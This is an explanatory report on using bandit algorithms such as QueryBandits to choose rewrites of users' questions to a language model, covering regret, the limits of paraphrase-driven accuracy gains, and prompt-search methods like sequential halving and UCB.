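# Choosing prompt rewrites online with bandit algorithms, and what regret guarantees say about a language model's reliability

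## Rewriting questions for a language model, and bandit problems

Query rewriting means changing the wording of a user's question before a language model answers it. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including the question. Two wordings of the same question can therefore lead to different answers. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, found that rewording queries without changing their meaning made a model's outputs more varied and turned some wrong answers into sound ones.

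Here, a rewrite is a rule that turns the user's query into another query, for example by paraphrasing it or adding detail. The no-rewrite baseline sends the query unchanged. A rewrite that improves the answer to one question may make the answer to another worse. Bandit algorithms, a family of methods from statistics and machine learning, can learn from experience, query by query, which rewrite to use.

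*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents a selector of this kind, QueryBandits, developed at JPMorgan AI Research. The paper illustrates it with the question "Can you determine the number of integers between 6 and 74/5?" An earlier version, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025), gives the model's full answers to the original question and to a rewrite. Given the original, the model calculated that 74/5 is 14.8, listed the integers from 7 to 14 and counted eight. It then wrote that 8 was not among the answer choices, counted again, and suggested that the choices contained an error. QueryBandits picked a rewrite called Expand, which asked for the whole numbers in the range "starting from 6 up to the result of this division". Given this version, the model listed 6 to 14 and answered nine, which the paper marks as correct.

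In this example, the model's arithmetic was correct both times, and the two answers differ only over whether 6 belongs to the range. "Between" often excludes the end points, and on that reading eight is a correct answer to the original question. Cho and colleagues themselves trace the error to an ambiguous lower bound. The rewrite got the model to the expected answer by settling a point the user had left open. If it had settled that point the other way, the same correct reasoning would have produced an answer marked wrong. A rewrite can therefore raise the score either by helping the model use its existing knowledge or by changing the question's meaning.

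Researchers usually call a model's false answers hallucinations, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Cho and colleagues first define hallucination as output that is inaccurate relative to the model's internal understanding of the query and the reference material. Because outsiders cannot inspect that understanding in a commercial model, Cho and colleagues in practice treat any low-scoring answer as a hallucination. In this report, a hallucination is a factually wrong answer, whatever its score. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, although it is not a correct answer either.

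### The bandit problem

The name "bandit problem" comes from gambling. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which look alike but pay out at different rates, and has to find out which one to play by playing them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The reward comes at random from that arm's fixed distribution, which the algorithm does not know in advance. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the T rounds.

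The original application was the design of medical trials, where each arm is a treatment, each round is a patient, and the reward is how well the patient does. A more recent application is choosing a headline for each visitor to a news site, with a reward of 1 for a click. Similarly, in rewriting, each arm is a rewrite, each round is an incoming query, and the reward is a number that the algorithm receives after the model answers. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

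The problem is hard because the algorithm receives a reward only for the arm it chose. If it expands a query and the model then answers wrongly, that result doesn't show whether a paraphrase would have worked. A doctor faces the same restriction, since nobody can give one patient two treatments and compare the outcomes. With a language model, the restriction is partly financial. An operator could get what Slivkins calls full feedback by sending every version of the query to the model and scoring every answer, but five rewrites would mean paying for five answers and scoring them all.

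Limited feedback creates a conflict between exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far. An algorithm that only exploits may settle on a mediocre rewrite because the best one happened to fail on its first query, and then never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. One that only explores keeps sending users' questions through rewrites even after the evidence suggests they are bad. Every bandit algorithm compromises between the two. Perhaps the crudest is Explore-First, which tries each arm a fixed number of times and then uses the arm with the highest average reward for the remaining rounds.

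### Contexts and policies

In the basic problem, the algorithm has no information that distinguishes one round from another before it chooses. But queries differ in ways that are visible before a rewrite is chosen. For example, one may contain a technical term, another a pronoun with no clear referent, and another three nested clauses. The context is the information the algorithm has about the query when it chooses a rewrite. In QueryBandits, the context is a list of linguistic features, each either present or absent.

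In bandit problems with contexts, Slivkins points out that any one arm may be great for some contexts and terrible for others, so the algorithm should look for a good policy rather than a single good arm. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an arm, or to a set of probabilities over the arms. One example is "If the query contains a technical term, define it; otherwise simplify the query." "Always paraphrase" is also a policy, though it ignores the context.

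Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all queries contain a technical term. A rewrite that defines terms leads to a correct answer on 80% of those queries and 50% of the others. A rewrite that simplifies succeeds on 50% of the queries with a technical term and 70% of the others. Used on every query, the first rewrite gives 65% correct answers and the second 60%. Choosing the first for queries with a technical term and the second for the rest gives 75%. This gain depends on the feature predicting which rewrite will work. If each rewrite had the same success rate with and without technical terms, the context would not help, and the algorithm would waste queries learning whether it did.

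### Regret

Total reward alone is an unfair measure of a bandit algorithm because some problems are harder than others. A selector that gets 60% of answers right may have done very well if the questions were obscure, but badly if they were easy. Researchers therefore usually compare the algorithm with a benchmark on the same problem. When there is no context, the standard benchmark is the best fixed arm, which is the one that someone who knew every arm's average reward in advance would play every time. Regret is the amount by which the algorithm's total reward falls short of this benchmark.

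Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ\* for the highest of these means, and a_t for the arm that the algorithm chooses in round t. The cumulative regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = T·μ\* − Σ μ(a_t),

where the sum runs over all rounds from 1 to T. The first term is the expected reward from playing the best arm throughout, and the second is the expected reward from the arms that the algorithm actually played. Other benchmarks exist, among them the best policy when there are contexts and, in the QueryBandits experiments, the best rewrite for each individual query.

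In a small example, an algorithm chooses among three rewrites for each of ten queries and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Paraphrasing leads to a correct answer with probability 0.7, simplifying with probability 0.6 and expanding with probability 0.4, but the algorithm is not given these probabilities. It runs Explore-First with two tries per rewrite, which takes up the first six queries. If paraphrasing succeeds once, simplifying twice and expanding not at all, then simplifying has the highest average reward, and the algorithm uses it for the last four queries.

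| Rewrite | Mean reward | Loss per use | Times chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Simplify | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expand | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 10 | 1.2 |

The formula gives the same result, since 10 × 0.7 is 7, the means of the chosen arms add up to 5.8, and the difference is 1.2. Exploration adds 0.8 of this however the tries turn out. The other 0.4 comes from settling on the wrong rewrite.

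Regret in this definition depends on the means of the chosen arms, not on whether individual answers happen to be right. The model could get eight of the ten queries right, or only three, and the regret would still be 1.2 as long as the choices were the same. Luck does affect the choices, because the algorithm bases them on a few random outcomes. Results about bandits therefore usually concern expected regret, the average over all the ways the run could have gone. In the example, if Explore-First breaks ties at random, it settles on paraphrasing only about 48% of the time, and its expected regret is about 1.14. Picking a rewrite at random for each query would have an expected regret of about 1.33, which is only slightly higher because ten queries are too few for the algorithm to learn much.

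Most of the theory concerns how regret grows with T. If the algorithm in the example keeps simplifying, it loses 0.1 on every further query and its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret R(T)/T tends to zero, the growth is sublinear and the algorithm is a "no-regret" learner. The name is somewhat misleading, since total regret can still increase without limit. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 queries, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, while the average regret per query falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001.

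Explore-First with two tries per rewrite is not a no-regret learner, because the chance of settling on the wrong rewrite stays the same however long the run. Over 10,000 queries, its expected regret in the example would be about 855. Slivkins proves that Explore-First achieves sublinear regret if the number of tries per rewrite grows with the planned number of rounds, but more slowly. As the planned run gets longer, the algorithm then becomes more likely to pick the best rewrite, or one nearly as good, and exploration takes up a smaller share of the queries.

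### Why a bandit and not full reinforcement learning

Bandit problems are the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn actions from rewards. In general, an action also changes the situation in which the next one is taken. A chess program may benefit from giving up a piece twenty moves later, so to learn from the game it has to work out which moves contributed to the win. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, includes a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A bandit algorithm doesn't need to model these transitions. In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) note that bandit methods are simpler and need less computation because they rely on immediate feedback. They list choosing prompts, the texts that users or developers give a model, as one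 use for these methods.

Rewriting a single question suits this simpler model. The algorithm chooses one rewrite, the language model gives one answer, and that answer is scored immediately. The next query usually comes from another user with another problem, and the previous choice doesn't affect it. Cho and colleagues justify their design in much the same way, arguing that estimating long-term effects would require repeated queries from the same group of users, whereas most interactions are a single exchange. They add that the algorithm doesn't need to model how an answer is produced word by word, because its only decision comes before the first word.

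Their remaining argument, that averaging correctness over very different queries hides what is particular to each one, is less convincing. It is a good reason to use context, but not an argument against reinforcement learning, where the state can include the same information about the query. A contextual bandit also averages over all queries that share the same features.

The bandit model fits less well when one exchange affects the next. In a long conversation, rewriting the first question may change the answer and then the user's follow-up, and a misunderstanding may show only several turns later. If the algorithm rewrites every message, its early choices affect its later ones, so an immediate score for each answer misses part of their effect. The bandit model can still fit a long task if the algorithm rewrites only the opening instruction and receives one score at the end, because it then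 makes one choice and gets one reward, however many steps the language model takes in between.

### From reward to correct answers

In the worked example, the reward was 1 exactly when the answer was correct, so a regret of 1.2 meant that the algorithm's choices led, on average, to 1.2 fewer correct answers than paraphrasing every query would have. A regret of zero would still have left three answers in ten wrong, because the best rewrite was right only 70% of the time. Outside a test there is often no answer key, and the reward must come from a substitute, such as another model's verdict on the answer. An algorithm can then become very good at earning reward without becoming equally good at producing true answers. Regret measures lost reward, but a user asking about reliability wants to know how often the answers are correct. What must be true of the reward and the benchmark before that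 user can infer anything from low regret?

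## How far rewording can raise accuracy

Even when the reward measures correctness perfectly, the available wordings limit how accurate a selector and its benchmark can be. If the model answers a question wrongly in every available wording, the selector's choice can't make the answer correct.

### The range open to a selector

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with a fixed list of wordings (the original and a few rewrites), and a model always gives the same answer to the same text. A researcher sends the model every wording and marks the answers. The model is right on every wording of 600 questions, wrong on every wording of 250, and right on only some wordings of the remaining 150.

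Any selector gets the 600 questions right and the 250 wrong. Its choices affect only the other 150, so its accuracy is between 60% and 75%. The per-query oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a successful wording when one exists, reaches 75%. Headroom is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the no-rewrite baseline. If the original wording works for 90 of the 150 questions, the baseline is 69% and the headroom is 6 points.

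A test that contains only the 150 wording-sensitive questions makes a selector look much better than it would be in use. If the selector raises accuracy on them from 50% to 60%, it gets 15 more answers right, which raises accuracy over all 1,000 questions by 1.5 points, from 67.5% to 69%. Cho and colleagues tested QueryBandits on questions of this kind, keeping those that GPT-4o answered correctly as originally worded but got wrong in one to three of five rewordings. Estimating the gain in ordinary use would require multiplying the gain on such a test by the share of ordinary queries that are similarly sensitive.

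### From regret to accuracy

Let c(x, a) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly in wording a, and 0 otherwise. On question x_t, the oracle scores the highest value of c(x_t, a) over all wordings a, and the selector scores c(x_t, a_t) for the wording a_t that it chose. True regret against the oracle is the sum of the differences over T questions:

R_oracle(T) = Σ [max_a c(x_t, a) − c(x_t, a_t)].

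Dividing by T turns the first term into the oracle's accuracy and the second into the selector's. Rearranging gives

accuracy = oracle accuracy − R_oracle(T)/T.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any selector. In the example, a selector that succeeds on 110 of the 150 sensitive questions has a regret of 40, or 0.04 per question, so its accuracy is 75% − 4% = 71%.

On the 250 questions where every wording fails, the oracle and the selector both score zero, so a selector that received only these questions would have zero regret without ever producing a correct answer. Regret is also zero on the 600 questions where every wording works. Anyone who reports regret against the oracle therefore also needs to report the oracle's accuracy. The same identity holds for other benchmarks, with their accuracy in place of the oracle's, and the benchmarks in most regret theorems are weaker than the per-query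 oracle.

If the model's answers vary at random, c(x, a) becomes the probability of a correct answer, and the identity holds on average. Collecting only one answer per wording can then overestimate the ceiling. Suppose a question has six wordings and each succeeds with probability one half. The choice of wording makes no difference, so there is no headroom. But at least one of the six answers will be right about 98% of the time, and the question will look like one that a good rewrite could fix.

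### Measurements on recent models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the three groups for 13 models. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks 92–98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models answered with random sampling switched off. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for SimpleQA, which contains hard, short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

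| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average paraphrase | At least one paraphrase right | Every paraphrase right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 15.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
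| Qwen3-32B with thinking, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right in every paraphrase on a quarter of the questions, wrong in every paraphrase on about half, and inconsistent on the rest. Choosing the best paraphrase for each question would have raised accuracy by about 11 points. If the selector could also keep the original wording, the ceiling would be nearly 51%, because some questions worked only in that wording. The possible gain was smaller on grade-school mathematics, where GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and could have reached at most 96.5%. On TruthfulQA, the possible gain for Qwen3-32B fell from about 10 points to about 6 when the model wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering ("thinking"), though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions.

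The average paraphrase did slightly worse than the original in every row of the table. Rewording at random therefore gains nothing, and any improvement has to come from choosing the right paraphrase. Many answers can also change while average accuracy barely moves. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, an October 2026 study of four systems that answer questions about pathology images, found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase, although between 8% and 23% of the answers changed.

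Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found a much wider range in *The Wording Effect*. They gave eight open-weight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, in about 20 wordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these best and worst cases averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

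Part of the difference from the previous study comes from using more wordings and harsher changes. For example, Thakur and colleagues recast problems as program code or broke them into a series of smaller questions. Breaking problems up made the models fail on 48.9% of those they had previously answered correctly. The number of wordings matters because each one gives the model another chance to succeed or fail. Among the problems where rewording changed the verdict, 30% showed a change with one variation, 74% with five and 93% with ten. A ceiling measured with 20 wordings is therefore too high for a selector that has five.

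Thakur and colleagues also found that whenever a model scored above 60% on the original wording, more problems went from right to wrong in at least one rewording than from wrong to right. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points but lose up to 93. The finding is still a reason to keep the unchanged query among the arms when the model is already good at the task.

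### Luck and marking errors

It is unclear how much of this headroom a selector could capture. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any paraphrase as evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, because a lucky guess is unlikely when there are so many possible answers. That is plausible for a single answer to an open question, but less so for the best of many answers. MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Thakur and colleagues used, offers four options per question, so blind guessing on 20 wordings would hit the right option at least once 99.7% of the time. Mistral-7B's rise from 54.8% on the original wording to 92.4% in the best case is therefore little evidence of knowledge.

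Marking errors add up in the same way. If a marker mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, about 8% of questions with eight wrong answers will appear to have a successful wording. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk on the factual questions by requiring at least three of four LLM judges to agree. Thakur and colleagues used one judge and did not have humans check its verdicts or whether the rewordings were equivalent.

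To help separate the effect of rewording from that of random sampling, Watson and colleagues collected six answers to each of about 370,000 queries from GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older OpenAI model, with random sampling switched on. In one version of the experiment, the model answered the original query six times, and in the other it answered the original and five rewrites once each. At least one answer was right for 78.3% of queries in the first version and 79.4% in the second, while a single answer to the original was right about 68% of the time in both. Repetition alone therefore produced about ten points of apparent room for improvement, and rewording added about one more. Rewording added nothing for questions that came with neither a supporting passage nor answer options. It also reduced the share of queries with six correct answers from 56.4% to 44.3%.

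Repeated sampling cannot explain the results of Faghih and colleagues, because their models always gave the same answer to the same prompt. But trivial rewording can still change the answer when the decision is close. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, adding whitespace made the models lose 11.7% of their correct answers. A selector can learn from such reversals only if they follow a pattern that carries over to new questions. Counting successful wordings doesn't show whether such a pattern exists, so the oracle's accuracy may be far above what any learnable policy could reach.

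### Earlier work on prompt wording

Much of the earlier research compared prompt templates, the fixed text that a tester puts around every question. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cite differences of up to 76 accuracy points between templates. Their own method, PromptEval, estimates how accuracy is spread over 100 templates for about the cost of testing two. It marks a small sample of template–question pairs and fits a model in which the probability that template i succeeds on question j is

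1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i stands for the quality of the template and β_j for the difficulty of the question. Sharing these numbers across pairs lets the method predict the results of pairs that nobody tested. However, the formula ranks the templates in the same order for every question. PromptEval can therefore help to find a good fixed template, but it can't estimate how much would be gained by choosing a different one for each question.

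Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, dispute that models are as sensitive as such figures suggest. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to the scoring. Some tests use only the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Others require an exact match, so they mark a correct synonym as wrong. These scoring problems are a good reason to distrust the largest older figures, and may also affect the experiment by Watson and colleagues, who marked answers by partial text matching. The objection is weaker for the two 2026 studies of reworded questions, where LLM judges assessed the factual answers and accepted different phrasings.

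*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to make practical use of rewording. In its method, the model rephrases the question for itself before answering. Cho and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their Paraphrase arm. Faghih and colleagues tested a similar method on SimpleQA, in which each model wrote several paraphrases and then used all of them to give one answer. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but the gains were small, and some came with many more wrong answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. The accuracy identity doesn't capture the increase in wrong answers, since it counts both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero.

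### Predicting errors from the query

Watson and colleagues collected their six answers per query to train HalluciBot, a small classifier that reads a query and predicts, before a language model answers, whether it will err. They labelled a query hallucinatory if at least one of the answers to its six wordings was wrong. HalluciBot predicted this label correctly for 69.5% of the test queries and had an F1 score of 76.0. The F1 score combines the share of flagged queries that were hallucinatory with the share of hallucinatory queries that were flagged. About 59% of the test queries were hallucinatory, so a program that flagged every query would have an F1 score of about 74.4 but an accuracy of only 59%. HalluciBot therefore extracts some information from the query alone, but less than its F1 score suggests.

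The label also has a more basic weakness as a guide to rewriting, because it groups queries that fail in only some wordings, where a rewrite may help, with queries that fail in all six, where none of them does. The test set contained about 10,600 queries of the first kind and 3,000 of the second. A selector that could tell them apart could send the second kind to a different system instead of rewording them.

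Watson and colleagues used HalluciBot's predictions to guide rewriting, and they report 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They count a question as correct if any of several generated answers is correct, so this figure is an upper limit on the accuracy a user would see. Rewriting without HalluciBot's guidance reached 92.9% by the same measure. They also report that a single guided rewrite moved 30.2% of queries from the hallucinatory class to the safe one, and that picking the best of several rewrites moved 50.6%. But these classes are HalluciBot's own predictions, so picking the rewrite with the best predicted score will improve the prediction whether or not it improves the answer.

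### Raising the ceiling

Rewording cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it stores but fails to recall. They treated a fact as stored if a model could produce it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig but not to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club.

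GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Better prompts could in principle recover some of these facts, and the article text worked as a cue, which suggests that added context may help. But a rewrite can't reverse the question, because someone who asks which band played at the club would already have to know the answer to ask about Oasis. With thinking, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall without it.

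Facts that a model has not stored, such as a company's private records or events after its training, must come from outside the model. Retrieval can supply them by adding relevant documents to the prompt. In the experiment by Watson and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly answered at least one of six wordings for 97.4% of questions that came with a supporting passage and 67.3% of questions with neither a passage nor answer options. The two sets contained different questions, so the passages may not account for the whole gap. Tools such as a calculator or a search engine can also help a model give correct answers that it could not reach alone.

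On SimpleQA, switching from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 would raise accuracy more than choosing the best paraphrase of each question. Even with perfect selection among paraphrases, GPT-4.1-mini would have reached only 22.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original questions.

A rewrite can add knowledge only if the rewriting model supplies it. If a user asks when diplomats signed the treaty that ended the Thirty Years' War, a rewriter may name the Peace of Westphalia, which leaves the answering model only the date to recall. Two of the QueryBandits arms can produce such additions. Expand adds relevant entities and attributes, and Clarify Terms defines technical vocabulary. The highest accuracy that rewording can reach then depends on the knowledge in both models, and a false addition can spoil an answer that would have been right. When the rewriter is the stronger model, part of the improvement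 may come from its knowledge rather than the new wording. A simple check is to have the rewriter answer the same questions by itself and compare the scores.

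## Choosing the rewrites, the context and the kind of search

Before setting up a bandit algorithm, an operator has to decide whether it should find one prompt for the whole task or choose a prompt for each query, because the two aims call for different algorithms. If wordings rank in much the same order on every question, one search can find a good prompt that every later query can use. If different questions need different wordings, the operator needs a selector that chooses again for each query.

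### Finding one prompt for a task

An operator can search for a single prompt before launch, using questions with known answers. Only the final choice matters then, because a wrong answer during the search misleads no user and a test costs about the same whichever prompt it uses. Regret is therefore a poor measure of success. Bandit researchers call this problem best-arm identification. In its fixed-budget form, the algorithm can run a set number of tests and must then pick one arm. The aim is to maximize the chance of picking the best one.

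The simplest plan tests every prompt equally often, so clearly weak prompts get as many tests as close contenders. Elimination methods drop weak prompts along the way. One of them, sequential halving, divides the tests equally among several phases. In each phase, it tests all remaining prompts equally often and then drops the lower-scoring half. With eight prompts and 240 tests, it runs as follows.

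| Phase | Prompts left | Tests per prompt | Total tests | Prompts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 1 |

The two finalists get 70 tests each, compared with 30 under an even split. If each is right about 70% of the time and the operator counts all 70 tests, the standard error of the measured difference between them falls from about 12 percentage points to about 8. But the early cuts rest on little evidence. A prompt with a true accuracy of 70% gets five or fewer of its first ten questions right about 15% of the time, and may then be eliminated in the first phase.

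A more gradual method, successive rejects, drops one prompt at a time. With K prompts and a budget of B tests, each prompt still in the running has had

n_k = ⌈(B − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k))⌉, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

tests by the end of phase k. For four prompts and 100 tests, L is about 1.58, and the formula gives 16, 21 and 31. The prompt that drops out first therefore gets 16 tests, the next gets 21, and the last two get 31 each, which uses 99 of the 100.

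An algorithm built for low regret would divide the tests differently, because it moves to the apparent leader as soon as it can. Suppose one prompt is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and the budget is 200 tests. Giving each prompt 100 tests produces a regret of 10 and a standard error of 6.7 points in the measured difference. Giving the better prompt 180 tests and the weaker one 20 reduces the regret to 2, but raises the standard error to 11.5 points, because 20 tests give only a rough estimate of the weaker prompt's accuracy. Low-regret algorithms usually find the best prompt eventually, but they need more tests to do it reliably.

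### Prompt search since 2023

Researchers began applying these methods to prompts in 2023. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) treated prompt formats as arms and searched them with Thompson sampling, which picks arms using random draws from the current probability distributions over their values. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a language model criticise a prompt's mistakes and edit the prompt to fix them. A bandit algorithm then chose which of the many new versions to keep, treating each version as an arm and testing it on randomly chosen training examples.

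Pryzant and colleagues found that the upper confidence bound method (UCB) usually worked best. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. They had expected successive rejects to do better, since theory favours it for finding the best arm. With 25 tests per prompt, UCB reached an F1 score of 0.83 at detecting attempts to break a model's rules, against 0.82 for sequential halving, 0.81 for successive rejects and 0.77 for an even split. On fake-news detection, the scores were 0.66, 0.64, 0.62 and 0.59, in the same order.

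A year later, *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Its framework, TRIPLE, treats prompt selection as a bandit problem in which the candidate prompts are the arms, sending the model a question with one of them is a pull, and the answer's score is the reward. The reward varies because both the question and the model's answer vary. With 30 prompts and 150 tests on GPT-3.5, sequential halving chose prompts that scored on average 15% higher than those chosen by dividing the tests evenly among the prompts, and 5% higher than those chosen by UCB. These averages cover 12 tasks, chosen from 47 to leave out those on which every prompt did very badly or almost perfectly.

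The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pryzant and colleagues gave UCB a large exploration bonus, which makes it spread its tests more like a best-arm method, and they wanted to keep four good prompts rather than one. They also averaged only three runs on 150 test examples, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little. The safer conclusion is that elimination and UCB both beat an even split of the tests, as they did in both studies.

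The advantage also depends on a tight budget. With 150 tests for 30 prompts, sequential halving has five phases of 30 tests, so it drops half the prompts after testing each on one question. When Shi and colleagues raised the budget to 900 tests, all the methods did about equally well. An operator with a cheap model and automatic marking may not need a clever search.

Basic elimination fails when there are more prompts than tests. In that case, TRIPLE uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that testing one prompt also provides evidence about similar ones. One variant clusters the prompts and finds a good cluster before searching within it. Another trains a model to predict each prompt's score from its embedding.

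*Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already combined prediction with a search that writes its own instructions. Vicuna, an open-weight model, turns a list of numbers and some worked examples of the task into an instruction. ChatGPT then answers a set of validation questions with that instruction, and the average score becomes the reward. A small neural network learns to predict the score from Vicuna's internal representation of the input. Each round, the algorithm picks the input with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty bonus. INSTINCT needs questions with known answers and produces one instruction for the whole task. Shi and colleagues object that the underlying algorithm, NeuralUCB, aims at low regret. With 150 prompts and 100 tests, their predictor variant beat NeuralUCB by 45% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on Llama 2, although they tested NeuralUCB on a fixed pool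 of prompts and not as part of INSTINCT.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work uses different arms and feedback. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) treats general prompt-writing strategies as the arms, inside an existing optimiser called EvoPrompt. Thompson sampling did best of the three selection methods tested. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues describes "dueling" bandits, which learn from comparisons between two prompts when no numerical score is available. It also covers algorithms that choose and order the worked examples in a prompt, learn from old logs, or let several organisations share what they learn without sharing their data. Comparisons make feedback easier to collect, but people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Chen and colleagues add that many methods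 still pick from a pool fixed in advance, and that the risk of identifying the wrong prompt as best remains when the pool is very large.

### The design of QueryBandits

Most of this work gives every query the same prompt. Shi and colleagues left input-dependent prompts for future research, and *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2026) describes contextual bandits that adjust prompts to the type of query and the user. QueryBandits applies the same idea to rewriting the query itself. Each of its five arms is a fixed rewriting instruction to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

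| Rewrite | What the instruction requires | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Use clearer and more varied wording; add and remove nothing | – |
| Simplify | Remove nested clauses; use short subject–verb–object phrasing | Do not invent details |
| Disambiguate | Replace vague pronouns and time expressions with explicit names and dates | Insert a placeholder |
| Expand | State implicit context, such as scope, period, place or units, if the query entails it | Insert a placeholder |
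| Clarify Terms | Add a brief definition after each technical term whose meaning is standard | Insert a placeholder |

All five instructions also require the rewriter to preserve the meaning or intent of the query. Placeholders such as [DATE] are meant to stop the rewriter from guessing, but the rewritten query goes straight to the answering model, so nobody fills them in. "When did they sign it?" may become a question with two gaps, which is no easier to answer than the original. Placeholders would be more useful in a system that could ask the user a follow-up question.

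The 17 features that make up the context fall into five groups:

- **Structure:** references such as "it" or "that one", and multiple subordinate clauses.
- **Fit between question and task:** a mismatch between what the query asks for and the material supplied, unstated assumptions, and indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?"
- **Vocabulary:** rare words, negation, superlatives, and words with several related meanings.
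- **Style:** answerability, excessive detail, subjectivity, and ambiguity.
- **Grounding:** a clear goal, explicit constraints such as dates or places, named entities, and the need for specialist knowledge.

GPT-4o assigns the tags from a definition and an example of each feature, with random sampling switched off. Cho and colleagues tagged 1,000 queries five times each and found that about 99.3% of individual tags agreed. If the disagreements were independent, about one query in nine would get at least one different tag on a second run. The tagger is therefore consistent, but it could make the same mistake five times. Some definitions are also unclear. The paper describes answerability in one place as the absence of speculative, sarcastic or rhetorical phrasing, and in another as having a verifiable answer. The example it gives, "What is the exact number of galaxies?", has no verifiable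 answer.

For each query, QueryBandits then goes through six steps:

1. GPT-4o tags the query.
2. The bandit algorithm receives the tags, but not the text, and selects a rewrite.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the query according to that rewrite's instruction.
4. A slightly older version of GPT-4o answers the rewritten query.
5. A scoring procedure compares the answer with a reference answer and produces a reward between 0 and 1.
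6. The algorithm uses the reward to update its estimate for the rewrite it selected.

The method doesn't change the answering model, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can use but not modify. It does require extra model calls. Cho and colleagues count an average of 688 tokens, or word fragments, per query, including 249 for the answering step. The true total is probably higher, because the count seems to leave out the rewriting instructions. Each instruction is more than 40 words long, but the reported rewriter input averages only 29 tokens.

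### How many rewrites, and what context

Each extra rewrite can raise the per-query oracle's accuracy but leaves the algorithm with less evidence about each one. The linear algorithms in QueryBandits learn a separate weight for every feature and rewrite, or 85 weights for five rewrites. Each test has about 1,050 queries, which gives 210 per rewrite if the algorithm uses the rewrites equally. With 20 rewrites, the algorithm would have 340 weights to learn and only about 52 queries per rewrite. A short list of clearly different rewrites is therefore a sensible start, unless the algorithm can share evidence between similar ones, as TRIPLE does with embeddings.

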